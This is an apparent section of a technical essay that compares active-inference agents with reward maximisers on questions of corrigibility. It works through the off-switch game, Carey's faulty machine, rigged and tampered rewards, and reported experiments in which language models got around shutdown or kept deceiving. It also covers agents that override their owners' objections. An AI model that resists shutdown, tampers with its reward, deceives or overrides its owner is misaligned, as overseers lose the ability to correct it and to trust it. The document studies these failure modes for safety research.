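The reward maximiser asks its owner exactly when the answer is worth more than the interruption, so its figure is the benchmark. The one-step EFE agent guesses too soon, and the closed-loop EFE agent sometimes asks when the answer isn't worth the interruption.

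Excessive questioning gets much worse when the agent's model includes unknown facts that are irrelevant to the errand. Suppose the agent knows that the owner wants cheese, but not which of ten equally likely colours is the owner's favourite. Asking about the colour scores 2.30 − 0.2 = 2.10 and delivering the cheese scores 1, so the agent asks first. If the model includes twenty such facts, the agent asks twenty questions, at a total penalty of 4, before it completes an errand worth 1. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because the agent expects to deliver the cheese afterwards anyway. A designer can avoid this by giving credit only for information about w, but the agent will still ask what the owner wants when the kitchen is empty and it can deliver neither item.

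The opposite mistake is to average the owner's possible preferences before planning. Designers often replace an uncertain reward with its average, which leaves behaviour unchanged in many problems. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this assumes the agent can't learn anything more about the reward. In the errand, the average reward is 0 for either item, so an agent that plans with it calculates no benefit from asking. Averaging the preference probabilities instead of their logarithms is worse. The wanted item has a weight of e and the unwanted one 1/e, so each item gets an average weight of 1.54, whose logarithm is 0.43, and a blind guess looks nearly as good as asking.

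### Assistance games and the off switch

The best-developed argument for building agents that are unsure what people want comes from assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sums up their three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

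Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the idea to a machine with an off switch. The machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the machine doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, waiting is the best choice when

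E[π(U) U] > max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the machine's expected value from waiting, and the right side is the larger of its expected values from acting and from switching itself off. A person who never makes a mistake stops every harmful action and allows every useful one. The left side is then at least as large as the right, and it is strictly larger whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being useful and some to it being harmful. This is the theorem that free information has non-negative value, with the person's decision as the information. The result holds for a machine that only maximises expected value, without an epistemic term.

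Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure that its owner wants the cheese, and it can either deliver the cheese or do nothing. Delivering it at once is worth 0.4. If the agent announces the plan first, a faultless owner approves it 70 per cent of the time and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.7. If the owner gives the wrong verdict with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 − e. More generally, when the stakes are equal and the agent is more than 50 per cent sure, the advantage of waiting over acting is

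1 − p − e

The agent should therefore wait only if the owner is less likely than the agent to be wrong. An agent that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for an owner who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of waiting = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

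Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction is any decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections came at random. If the person makes no mistakes and the mean is 1, the advantage is 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. The advantage stays positive, but once the machine is fairly confident, even a slightly unreliable person can cancel it.

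Deferring isn't always right, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A designer could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions available to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Milli and colleagues' related finding that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can do better than one that follows every instruction.

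Expected free energy (EFE) makes an agent slightly more willing to wait for its owner's verdict. Suppose the agent is 97 per cent sure of its plan and the owner errs 5 per cent of the time. A reward maximiser expects a reward of 0.94 from acting and 0.92 from waiting, so it acts. The verdict also provides 0.073 nats of information, which is enough to make an EFE agent wait. When the agent is 99 per cent sure, the verdict provides only 0.026 nats and both agents act.

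Later work extends these results and identifies their limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the game to other beliefs and kinds of human irrationality. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should, but only under strict conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, that the agent knows what the person has observed, and that it fully controls whether it shuts down.

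### Proposals from active inference

Two proposals apply active inference to the same problem, but neither has a proven result comparable to the off-switch theorem. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) suggest that an agent should learn other people's models of the world. In active inference, a person's model includes their preferences, so an agent that learned it would know what to do for them. Da Costa and colleagues call their account conceptual because no one has yet built active inference agents that can learn models so different from their own.

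Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log probability that the person's own model gives to what the person experiences, and harm as the negative of that value. As an illustration, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. The agent's preference prior makes low harm more probable than high harm. By minimising expected free energy, the agent steers towards low harm and also tries to resolve its uncertainty about how the person is doing. They expect such an agent to begin by asking clarifying questions when it gets an unfamiliar request. But in the errand example, a one-step agent that is 80 per cent sure delivers the item without asking.

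The definition of well-being also allows the agent to raise it by changing what the person expects. Suppose a person gives cheese a probability of 0.9 and water 0.1. Receiving cheese then has a log probability of −0.11, and receiving water −2.30. The agent could deliver cheese, or it could persuade the person to expect water and then deliver water. Both outcomes can be equally good by this measure.

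Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge related dangers. An agent can use a good understanding of people to manipulate them, and even a benevolent agent might tell white lies. It might also override an explicit order if it judged that people would be better off. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. The same difficulty arises in the off-switch game, where a sufficiently confident agent stops deferring to a person it thinks is mistaken.

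*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes storing an agent's beliefs and preferences as sentences that a large language model reads and revises. People could then inspect and edit the preferences. Several agents would work in layers, each passing preferences to the layer below, with human values at the top. The language model would rank plans by comparing in words how informative each one is and how well it satisfies the preferences.

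Separating beliefs from preferences in readable text would make some errors easier to find, if the text governs what the agent does. Wen also proposes experiments on a set of visual puzzles to test the framework's safety, and argues that an agent that minimises surprise will tend to accept correction. That argument depends on the planning objective, because a correction changes the agent's beliefs and the objective of the first agent in the table penalises such changes.

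### When the agent has nothing left to ask

In assistance games, an agent defers to a person because the person knows something that it doesn't. Each answer the person gives reduces this advantage, and with it the agent's reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Once an agent has learned all it can about what people want, it has no reason to let them overrule it. If it has reached the wrong conclusion, it will resist correction just as an agent with a fixed goal would.

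An agent may stop deferring before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If another source were available, the agent might disable its off switch, use that source, and then decide for itself.

In the cheese example, the agent is 70 per cent sure that its owner wants the cheese, and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, so waiting for the owner's verdict has an expected value of 0.6. If the agent could instead disable the switch and study the owner's past behaviour until it could judge the plan with 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value would rise to 0.69. If the owner never erred, waiting would have an expected value of 0.7, and the agent would do better to wait.

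Supporters of assistance games can reply that this agent does no harm if its conclusion is right. It then delivers the cheese when the owner wants it and otherwise leaves it alone, more reliably than if it had followed the owner's verdicts. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can specify a starting belief and a learning rule that reliably lead to what people want. An off switch is needed mainly if they can't, and in that case the agent must accept correction even when its calculation goes against it. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

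Some researchers think that an agent that accepts correction will tend to keep accepting it. *The Veto Variable* cites Paul Christiano's argument that a roughly correctable agent would help people fix its remaining faults, but adds that no existing result settles the question.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to defer. In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 to a person and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky option's value and advises the machine. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54.

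The faulty machine values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the machine is faulty and the outcome is bad, which gives the person an average loss of 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the person can expect to lose about 1 by using the machine. Adding a shutdown instruction that the machine can refuse makes no difference, because shutting down scores 0.

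The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the machine correctly infers what the person wants. Carey proposes hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction. The person can then recommend the safe option and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. A designer has to verify one small part of the program instead of every belief and reward in it.

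That protection disappears if the machine can avoid the situation where the instruction works. A faulty machine will take a detour around the shutdown button to reach what it wrongly scores at 54. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes even a working one shut down, so the person gains nothing. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing works if the detour has a small drawback for the machine, but fails if the detour has a small benefit, such as letting it reuse the button's parts.

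Another method is to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in small grids. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, so they had no reason to resist being stopped. Thorstad objects that they would also give up a longer run in which they could do far more good, and that this loss has no upper limit.

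### Changing the answer instead of learning it

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to make the goal easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. A career in banking gives a reward of 10 and one in medicine gives 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so a reward-maximising child will ask its mother.

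Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change what it expects to conclude. An information term doesn't prevent this, because the child knows both answers in advance and would learn nothing from hearing either. An EFE agent would therefore also ask the parent whose answer leads to the higher reward.

A process that isn't riggable can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

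Armstrong and colleagues call the safest kind of learning uninfluenceable. What the agent should want depends only on facts about the world, which its actions can reveal but not change. If both parents always agree, asking either one simply shows the child which career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable, and they propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened in a counterfactual case.

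In the errand, the designer controls this through the rules for how w changes. If w is what the owner wanted from the start, an answer is evidence about w, and the agent gains nothing by influencing what the owner says. If the designer instead defines w as whatever the owner last said, the agent can change it. If cheese is easier to fetch than water, the agent then has a reason to phrase the question so that the owner says "cheese". However, fixing w at the start ignores that people change their minds. A model that lets w change needs some way to separate changes the owner would endorse from changes the agent caused.

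An agent can also interfere with how people's approval reaches it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents with an incentive to alter the program that calculates their reward, or the human feedback used to train that program. It compares this to experiments in which researchers directly stimulated the pleasure centre of a rat's brain.

Curiosity could lead an agent to discover this opportunity. Suppose its reward has always appeared as a number on a screen when its owner was satisfied. The data fit equally well whether the reward is the owner's satisfaction or the number itself. The agent can tell these hypotheses apart only by changing the number without satisfying the owner. If it considers them equally likely, that experiment provides up to 0.693 nats of information, so an EFE agent has a direct reason to try it.

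A far-sighted reward maximiser also has a reason to test whether the number is the reward, even if it thinks this is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, controlling the number would earn 1 per step if the number is the reward, and 1,000 steps remain. If the agent gives that hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, a decisive early test is worth about 5, as much as ten steps of honest work. The designer can remove this motive by defining the agent's preferences over the owner's satisfaction and treating the number only as evidence of it. The agent then has nothing to gain from a false reading. This is harder to do when the agent learns its preferences from the number.

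### Why an agent would avoid correction

Free information can't lower a reward maximiser's expected score, so an agent that avoids being corrected must have some other reason. The correction may do more than inform it. Suppose an agent has a fixed preference for delivering cheese, worth +1, and its owner will stop it with probability q if it passes them. A reward maximiser then expects only 1 − q from passing the owner, and takes another route if it can.

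An EFE agent that plans in a closed loop also values finding out whether the owner objects. It passes the owner as long as that information is worth more than q, which is true until q reaches about 65 per cent. Curiosity therefore leads the agent to its owner unless an objection is very likely. If delivering the cheese is worth 3 instead of 1, the agent avoids the owner once q reaches 13 per cent.

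The result changes if the agent cares about whatever prompted the objection. Thorstad argues that an agent concerned for human welfare should treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Suppose such an agent expects a gain of 10 from its plan, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 instead. Its expected gain is about 9. If people are a hundred times as likely to request a shutdown when the plan would end in disaster, a request raises the chance of disaster to about 9 per cent. The agent now expects a loss of about 82 if it continues, so it shuts down willingly. As Thorstad acknowledges, this depends on the agent caring about such losses and not being badly confused about them, and Carey's faulty machine does not meet both conditions.

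Language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though the wording of their instructions had a large effect. Thorstad reports a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

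A team at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply, so unclear priorities may account for much of the resistance. The models had already received the warning, so they weren't avoiding information. They kept working because stopping would have interrupted the task.

An agent may also avoid an answer because its objective penalises any change in its beliefs. This is why the FEF agent in the table stops asking so early. With one-step planning, it would never ask. More reliable answers from the owner would make this agent less willing to ask, because they would change its beliefs more.

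The remaining cause is a model that can't represent what the correction says. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse an agent that can either be honest or try to deceive. Honesty earns a fixed reward, successful deception earns more, and getting caught brings a loss. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below

(success − honesty) / (success − caught)

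Xu and colleagues set rewards of 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for getting caught, which puts the threshold chance of getting caught at 45 per cent. Suppose the agent's model allows only chances of getting caught between 0 and 10 per cent. If the true chance is 90 per cent, the agent's estimate settles at 10 per cent, the closest value its model allows, so it keeps deceiving. They prove that deception is then the only stable behaviour, however high the true chance is. If the model instead allows only chances above the threshold, the agent always settles on honesty.

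They tested this on six families of language models, using system prompts to give each model one of three ranges of belief about the risk of getting caught. Over 50 rounds, models with the low range kept deceiving almost every time, even as the true risk approached 100 per cent. Models with a range of 90 to 100 per cent almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Models with a range of 10 to 60 per cent deceived less often as the risk rose, but many kept deceiving above the threshold. Because the beliefs came from the prompt, the experiment may partly measure how closely models follow instructions when the evidence contradicts them. It doesn't show that training gives models beliefs this rigid.

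The theorem concerns deception, but the same mechanism could make an agent ignore corrections. Suppose an agent's model can't assign more than a 5 per cent chance to a plan being wrong after its owner objects. If a right plan gains 1 and a wrong plan loses 1, the agent always expects to gain at least 0.9 by continuing, so it overrides every objection, however often its owner turns out to be right. The same problem arises in the errand if the owner wants neither item but the model includes only cheese and water, because the agent can only treat "neither" as a mistake. A designer can reduce this risk by including a state for "something else" and giving it some probability from the start.

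Xu and colleagues also show how an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from approval. Their second agent chooses between agreeing with a user and giving an honest correction. Under its model, the more often users approve of one, the less often they approve of the other. Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 70 per cent. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that honesty would get only 40 per cent, and never tries it. This is a bad bootstrap like the bacterium's. It would persist even if users always approved of honesty, because the agent never gives the honest answers they would approve of.

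## Testing what drives an agent to or from the cue

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone why an agent visits or avoids a cue. It may visit because it values the information itself, expects the reading to improve its next move, or likes the cue's light. It may stay away because it is indifferent or averse to information, because the visit carries too large a penalty, or because it plans too few steps ahead to use the reading. Similarly, an agent that always agrees with a user may be badly informed, or its objective may penalise correction, and its answers look the same in both cases.

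Knowing the name of an agent's objective isn't enough to tell what drives it to or from the cue. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines agents that estimate expected free energy with neural networks. The epistemic term can encourage or discourage exploration, depending on how the programmer defines its distributions. One agent that minimised expected free energy chose the action "down" almost exclusively and performed poorly, although its objective alone would have led one to expect exploration.

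### A maze with four switches

A better test keeps the agent the same and changes the maze. It can start from the comparison in the first section, where one side branch has a cue and a matching one is blank. Both arms stay shut until the agent has visited a branch, and it may then enter an arm or stay out. The experimenter can change four things:

- **Information.** A broken cue lights up left or right at random.
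- **Use.** If both arms pay half the time, knowing the side doesn't help the agent get a reward.
- **Price.** Each visit to the cue carries a fixed penalty.
- **Hazard.** Each visit has a 1 per cent chance of a shock that scores −100, though the agent still reads the cue.

The table gives predictions for the preferences and payoffs of the running example. Each number is the cue branch's score minus the blank branch's score. The one-step reward maximiser considers only its next move, while the other three agents plan both moves in a closed loop. The FEF agent uses its preferences in place of the likelihood.

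| Cue | Full EFE agent | Bayes-optimal reward maximiser | One-step reward maximiser | FEF agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, free | Visits, +1.13 | Visits, +0.80 | No preference | Visits, +0.11 |
| Broken, free | No preference | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Useless, free | Visits, +0.69 | No preference | No preference | Avoids, −0.69 |
| Useful, price 0.5 | Visits, +0.63 | Visits, +0.30 | Avoids, −0.50 | Avoids, −0.39 |
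| Useless, price 0.5 | Visits, +0.19 | Avoids, −0.50 | Avoids, −0.50 | Avoids, −1.19 |
| Useful, free, hazardous | Visits, +0.13 | Avoids, −0.20 | Avoids, −1.00 | Avoids, −0.89 |

The top row is close to the ordinary T-maze. Three of the four agents visit the cue there. The FEF agent is one of them, even though its objective penalises information, because the reward it expects afterwards just outweighs the penalty. When the cue is free but useless, only the EFE agent visits it and only the FEF agent avoids it. The two reward maximisers have no preference in that case, but only one of them visits the useful cue, so these two conditions are enough to tell all four agents apart.

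The broken cue can be used to test whether an agent likes or dislikes the cue for reasons unrelated to information. An agent that likes the light will go to a broken cue as readily as to a working one. An agent with a lower prior probability for the cue action, like those in the Reactivity Maze, will avoid both. An agent that uses the version of the FEF with no preferences will also avoid both, because the light is unpredictable. A light that always shows "left" would distinguish the last two agents. It is predictable and carries no information, so only the agent with the lower action prior would still avoid it.

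Increasing the penalty for visiting a cue until the visits stop measures how much the agent values a visit. The full EFE agent will accept a penalty of up to 1.13 for the useful cue and 0.69 for the useless one, while the Bayes-optimal agent will accept up to 0.80 for the useful cue and none for the useless one. A one-step EFE agent would accept up to 0.69 for either, because it doesn't account for the useful cue's later benefit.

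In the hazardous maze, the EFE agent takes a risk that lowers its expected reward by 1.0 to get a reading that raises it by only 0.8. All four agents weigh a hazard by its expected harm, so they treat a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 50 the same as a certain penalty of 0.5. An agent with a separate limit on risk would accept the penalty but might refuse the hazard, so running both versions shows whether an agent has such a limit.

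### Running the test

Much of this takes only a change of settings in pymdp. Setting the cue validity to 0.5 makes the cue uninformative, and setting the reward and punishment probabilities to zero makes the cue useless because both arms are empty. The penalty for visiting the cue goes into the preferences over cue readings. The blank branch and the hazard require changes to the maze. The agent in the demonstration knows about each change immediately, but a trained agent needs time to discover that the cue has become useless, and until then it may keep visiting the cue because it wrongly expects a reward.

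An agent that always takes its best-scoring action needs a way to break ties, and many programs pick whichever option comes first in the list. An indifferent agent could therefore visit the cue in every trial or in none, depending on the list order. If the experimenter swaps the two branches halfway through, an indifferent agent of this type will keep choosing the same position, while a cue-seeking agent will follow the cue.

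If the agent samples its actions, the number of trials the test needs depends on the condition. At a precision of 1, the FEF agent visits the useful free cue 53 per cent of the time, and it would take about 2,700 trials to distinguish that from indifference. It visits the useless cue 33 per cent of the time, and about 70 trials would usually be enough to distinguish that from indifference.

The experimenter can also let the agent become certain of the answer. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2019) simulated this by keeping the context the same from trial to trial. An agent with no added preference for the cue learned the context and then stopped visiting the cue. An agent with 0.5 added to its log preference for each cue reading visited the cue in every trial, however certain it was. In another simulation, the context changed halfway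 through, after 16 trials. The agent had been turning away from the cue, but it returned after a bad result from the risky option. When it started with a strong belief in the old context, it took several more trials to return.

### What return can hide

Four measures describe the results. The cue-visit rate is the share of trials in which the agent goes to the cue, and the goal rate is the share in which it gets the reward. Return is the total reward minus all penalties. Harm per visit is the number of harmful events divided by the number of visits to the cue.

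Return is the usual measure of success, but it can make a dangerous policy look as good as a safe one. Suppose a reward is worth 1, the path to a perfect cue has a 1 per cent chance of a fall, and the designer scores a fall at −10. One agent always takes the path, while another stays at the junction and reads the cue from a distance with 86 per cent reliability.

| Expected over 100 trials | Walks to the cue | Reads from the junction |
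|---|---|---|
| Visits to the cue | 100 | 0 |
| Rewards | 89.1 | 78.8 |
| Falls | 1 | 0 |
| Return | 79.1 | 78.8 |

The returns are almost equal only because the designer chose to score a fall at −10. If a fall is really as bad as losing 100 rewards, the first agent's return should be −10.9. A short test can be even more misleading, because there is a 37 per cent chance that the first agent won't fall at all in 100 trials. It would then score about 90 and look clearly better.

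Harm per visit also shows a danger that harm per trial can understate. An agent that takes the same path in one trial out of ten falls about once in 1,000 trials. If a designer later raises its curiosity so that it goes every time, it will fall ten times as often, even though the path is no more dangerous.

### Empowerment and the governance of agents

Wilson and colleagues propose a different measure, which concerns what an agent could do from where it stands. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

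empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the next observation, and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions if each action always has its own distinct result, and zero if every action has the same result.

They calculate empowerment at three points in their simplified T-maze, where the agent can go left, right or to the cue. At the start, going left and going right have the same predicted results, because each brings cheese or a shock with equal probability. The agent effectively has two options, an arm or the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In an arm, it sees the same outcome whatever it does next, so its empowerment is 0. After reading the cue, it knows which arm brings cheese and which brings a shock, and another visit to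 the cue would repeat the reading. All three actions now have different results, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as low, intermediate and high agency. In their view, an agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, and one with intermediate empowerment responds to direct external controls and to changes in its preferences. A highly empowered agent needs controls that work through its own model, such as social norms or altered preferences. They conclude that governance must shift from external limits to internal ones as agents gather information.

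The calculations don't support that conclusion. They describe one small maze whose probabilities the researchers set by hand, and the study doesn't apply a governance measure to any agent. The maze does support part of the claim. Changing the preferences of an agent in an arm has no effect, because all its actions lead to the same result. But external limits still work on the agent that has read the cue. Locking both arms so that every move leaves the agent where it is prevents it from reaching the cheese and reduces its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 0.

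The values also depend on the version of empowerment. The researchers use one that is based on the agent's own beliefs and assumes that the agent is free to choose any action. If they took the agent's preferences into account, an agent that wants cheese would always have zero empowerment, because it would always go to the cue and then to the cheese. They also note that in pymdp's standard T-maze, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. The agent observes its own position in that maze, so going left and going right have different results even before it knows where the cheese is.

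Measuring empowerment doesn't show why an agent visited the cue either, because empowerment rises to 1.585 bits whether the agent went for the information, for the later reward or by chance.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest crediting an agent only for information about observations it has preferences over, such as cheese and shocks, so that it doesn't explore things that don't matter to it. Taken literally, this rule would give a one-step agent no credit for reading the cue, because the cue location never shows cheese or a shock. In the running example, the agent would gamble on an arm instead.

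### Working backwards from choices

Researchers who can't rebuild the maze or open up the agent can try to infer its drives from its choices. They write down several models of how it might decide, find the settings of each that make the recorded choices most probable, and compare the results. For a choice between a cue and a blank branch, a simple model is

P(visit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(V − c)))

where c is the price, V is everything the visit is worth to the agent, and γ is the precision. Suppose an agent visits 73 per cent of the time. The visit might be worth 1 more than its price at a precision of 1, or only 0.125 more at a precision of 8. A second price separates the two explanations. If the price rises by 0.5, the first agent still visits 62 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the general pattern: a bonus for information shifts the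 whole curve, and more randomness flattens it.

How visits change over time is further evidence of what drives them. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated rats choosing between a safe small reward and a risky large one, and separated the drive to learn about hidden states from the drive to learn the model's parameters. In one task, there was no cue, and the chance of the large reward was fixed but unknown. When that chance was 50 per cent, a rat that valued learning about parameters tried the risky option for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. A rat that valued only information about hidden states never explored the risky option, because it treated the unknown outcome as mere ambiguity.

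When a cue was available and the context changed in every trial, the rat that valued information about hidden states did best because it kept checking the cue. Exploration that fades therefore suggests that an agent is learning its model, while steady cue visits in a changing world suggest that it is tracking a hidden state. Random exploration also stays steady, but it isn't directed at the cue.

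These were all simulations, and none were fitted to recorded choices, though Schwartenbeck and colleagues compare their predictions with earlier animal experiments. Pigeons preferred an option worth two pellets to one worth three if the smaller option came with an early signal of how much food was coming. The signal couldn't change what they received, so it resembles the useless cue in the table. But the birds may instead have chosen it because they enjoyed anticipating the food. A T-maze cue avoids that problem because neither "left" nor "right" is better news than the other.

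Monkeys showed a stronger preference for early information when more water was at stake. A model with a fixed information bonus does not predict this change. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reproduced the effect by letting precision rise with the size of the reward. Precision may rise this way in monkeys, but if it is flexible enough, it can also make a model fit the data after the model's original prediction has failed.

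Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted rival models to human choices in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*. Twenty-five people played 120 rounds of an apple-collecting game while the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). A safe path always gave 6 apples, while a risky path gave between 0 and 12, depending on a context that changed at random. In some rounds, the player could give a ranger one apple to reveal the context.

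The players usually paid. Zhang and colleagues compared an active inference model with two reinforcement learning models, only one of which learned a model of the game. The active inference model had separate weights for reward, information about the context and information about the payoffs. It fitted best by the Bayesian information criterion, even though the criterion penalises each adjustable parameter and this model had five, while the other two had three and two.

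Asking the ranger was also worthwhile for the apples alone. The risky path gave an average of 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. Without asking, a player could expect 6 apples from either path. Asking let the player take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which raised the average to 7.8, or 6.8 after paying for the answer. A far-sighted reward maximiser who knew the payoffs would therefore ask every time.

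The players had to learn those payoffs, so the early rounds are more informative. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* includes a simulation of an agent that valued only reward. It rarely asked at first, because it expected 6 apples from either path, and it learned only slowly that asking earned more. People asked from the beginning, which is evidence against their being reward-seekers who don't plan to learn. But a Bayes-optimal reward-seeker would also ask early, since what it learned could earn it 0.8 apples in each later round where it could ask. The study didn't fit such a model. It also didn't include a broken or useless cue, so it tested only the table's case of a useful cue at a fixed price.

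The brain recordings don't resolve this. Activity near the front of the brain varied with expected free energy, but expected free energy includes reward, so a signal that tracked reward alone would vary with it too. A reviewer of *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* also urged caution about the locations of the activity, because they changed with the method of analysis.

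### What a fit can't identify

A good fit shows that a model describes the choices better than the other models the researchers tried. In a check called model recovery, Zhang and colleagues simulated players from each of their three models and refitted all three to the results. The model that had generated the data usually fitted best, so the method can distinguish between those three. The check does not test whether a fourth model would describe the choices better.

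*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) offers one such rival, in which an agent has a few sets of preferences, action biases and precision, and mixes them according to which situation it thinks it is in. Poschl fitted the model to a task in which the better option changes without warning and the agent can ask for a hint. In the fitted model, changes in behaviour such as hint-seeking came mainly from the action biases. An agent may therefore ask more often because a situation triggers a habit of asking, even if the weight on information stays the same.

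The method of scoring can also change the winner. The two common criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of observations and L the probability the fitted model gives to the data. Lower is better. With 120 observations, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 4.8 to the BIC. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) compared five models of the same choices. The AIC consistently favoured the fullest active inference model, while the BIC divided its support between two others.

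Some parameters can't be separated using choices alone. If a researcher doubles an agent's preferences and its weight on information and halves its precision, every choice probability stays the same. Choices can therefore show how much reward the agent would give up for a nat of information, but not the absolute size of its preferences or its weight on information. *Cognitive effort and active inference* reports a similar problem in a model of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. Simulated data revealed the difference between a person's motivation to make an effort and the effort the task required, but didn't reliably reveal both values.

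Planning depth is also hard to recover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how far ahead people look when crossing a road or driving on a highway. When the researchers simulated people with known settings and refitted the model, the estimates of how much planning depth varied with the situation had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the true values. The simulated people also followed the model's own policies, and real people may not.

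Changing the environment helps if the researcher already knows how the agent plans. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for an agent that always acts optimally, well-chosen environments reveal as much about its reward as any experiment could. Some differences, such as doubling every reward, never affect behaviour and so can't be detected. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that if the researcher doesn't know how the agent plans, behaviour alone can't uniquely identify both its goal and its way of planning, however many environments the researcher observes. For example, an agent that picks its best option behaves exactly like one with the opposite preferences that picks its worst. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, so they argue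 that the researcher has to add assumptions about what counts as rational.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find a related limit for agents whose patience changes with the length of a delay, as people's seems to. These agents' choices generally don't reveal enough about what they want for an observer to work out the best policy for them.

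The table has the same limits. It separates four agents whose planning methods, beliefs and preferences the experimenter has specified, and an unfamiliar agent may match none of its columns. A designer can check a model by fitting it without one condition, such as the hazard, and predicting the visit rate in that condition before testing it. If the prediction for the hazard fails, the model is missing something that affects how the agent responds to danger, however well it fitted the safe mazes.
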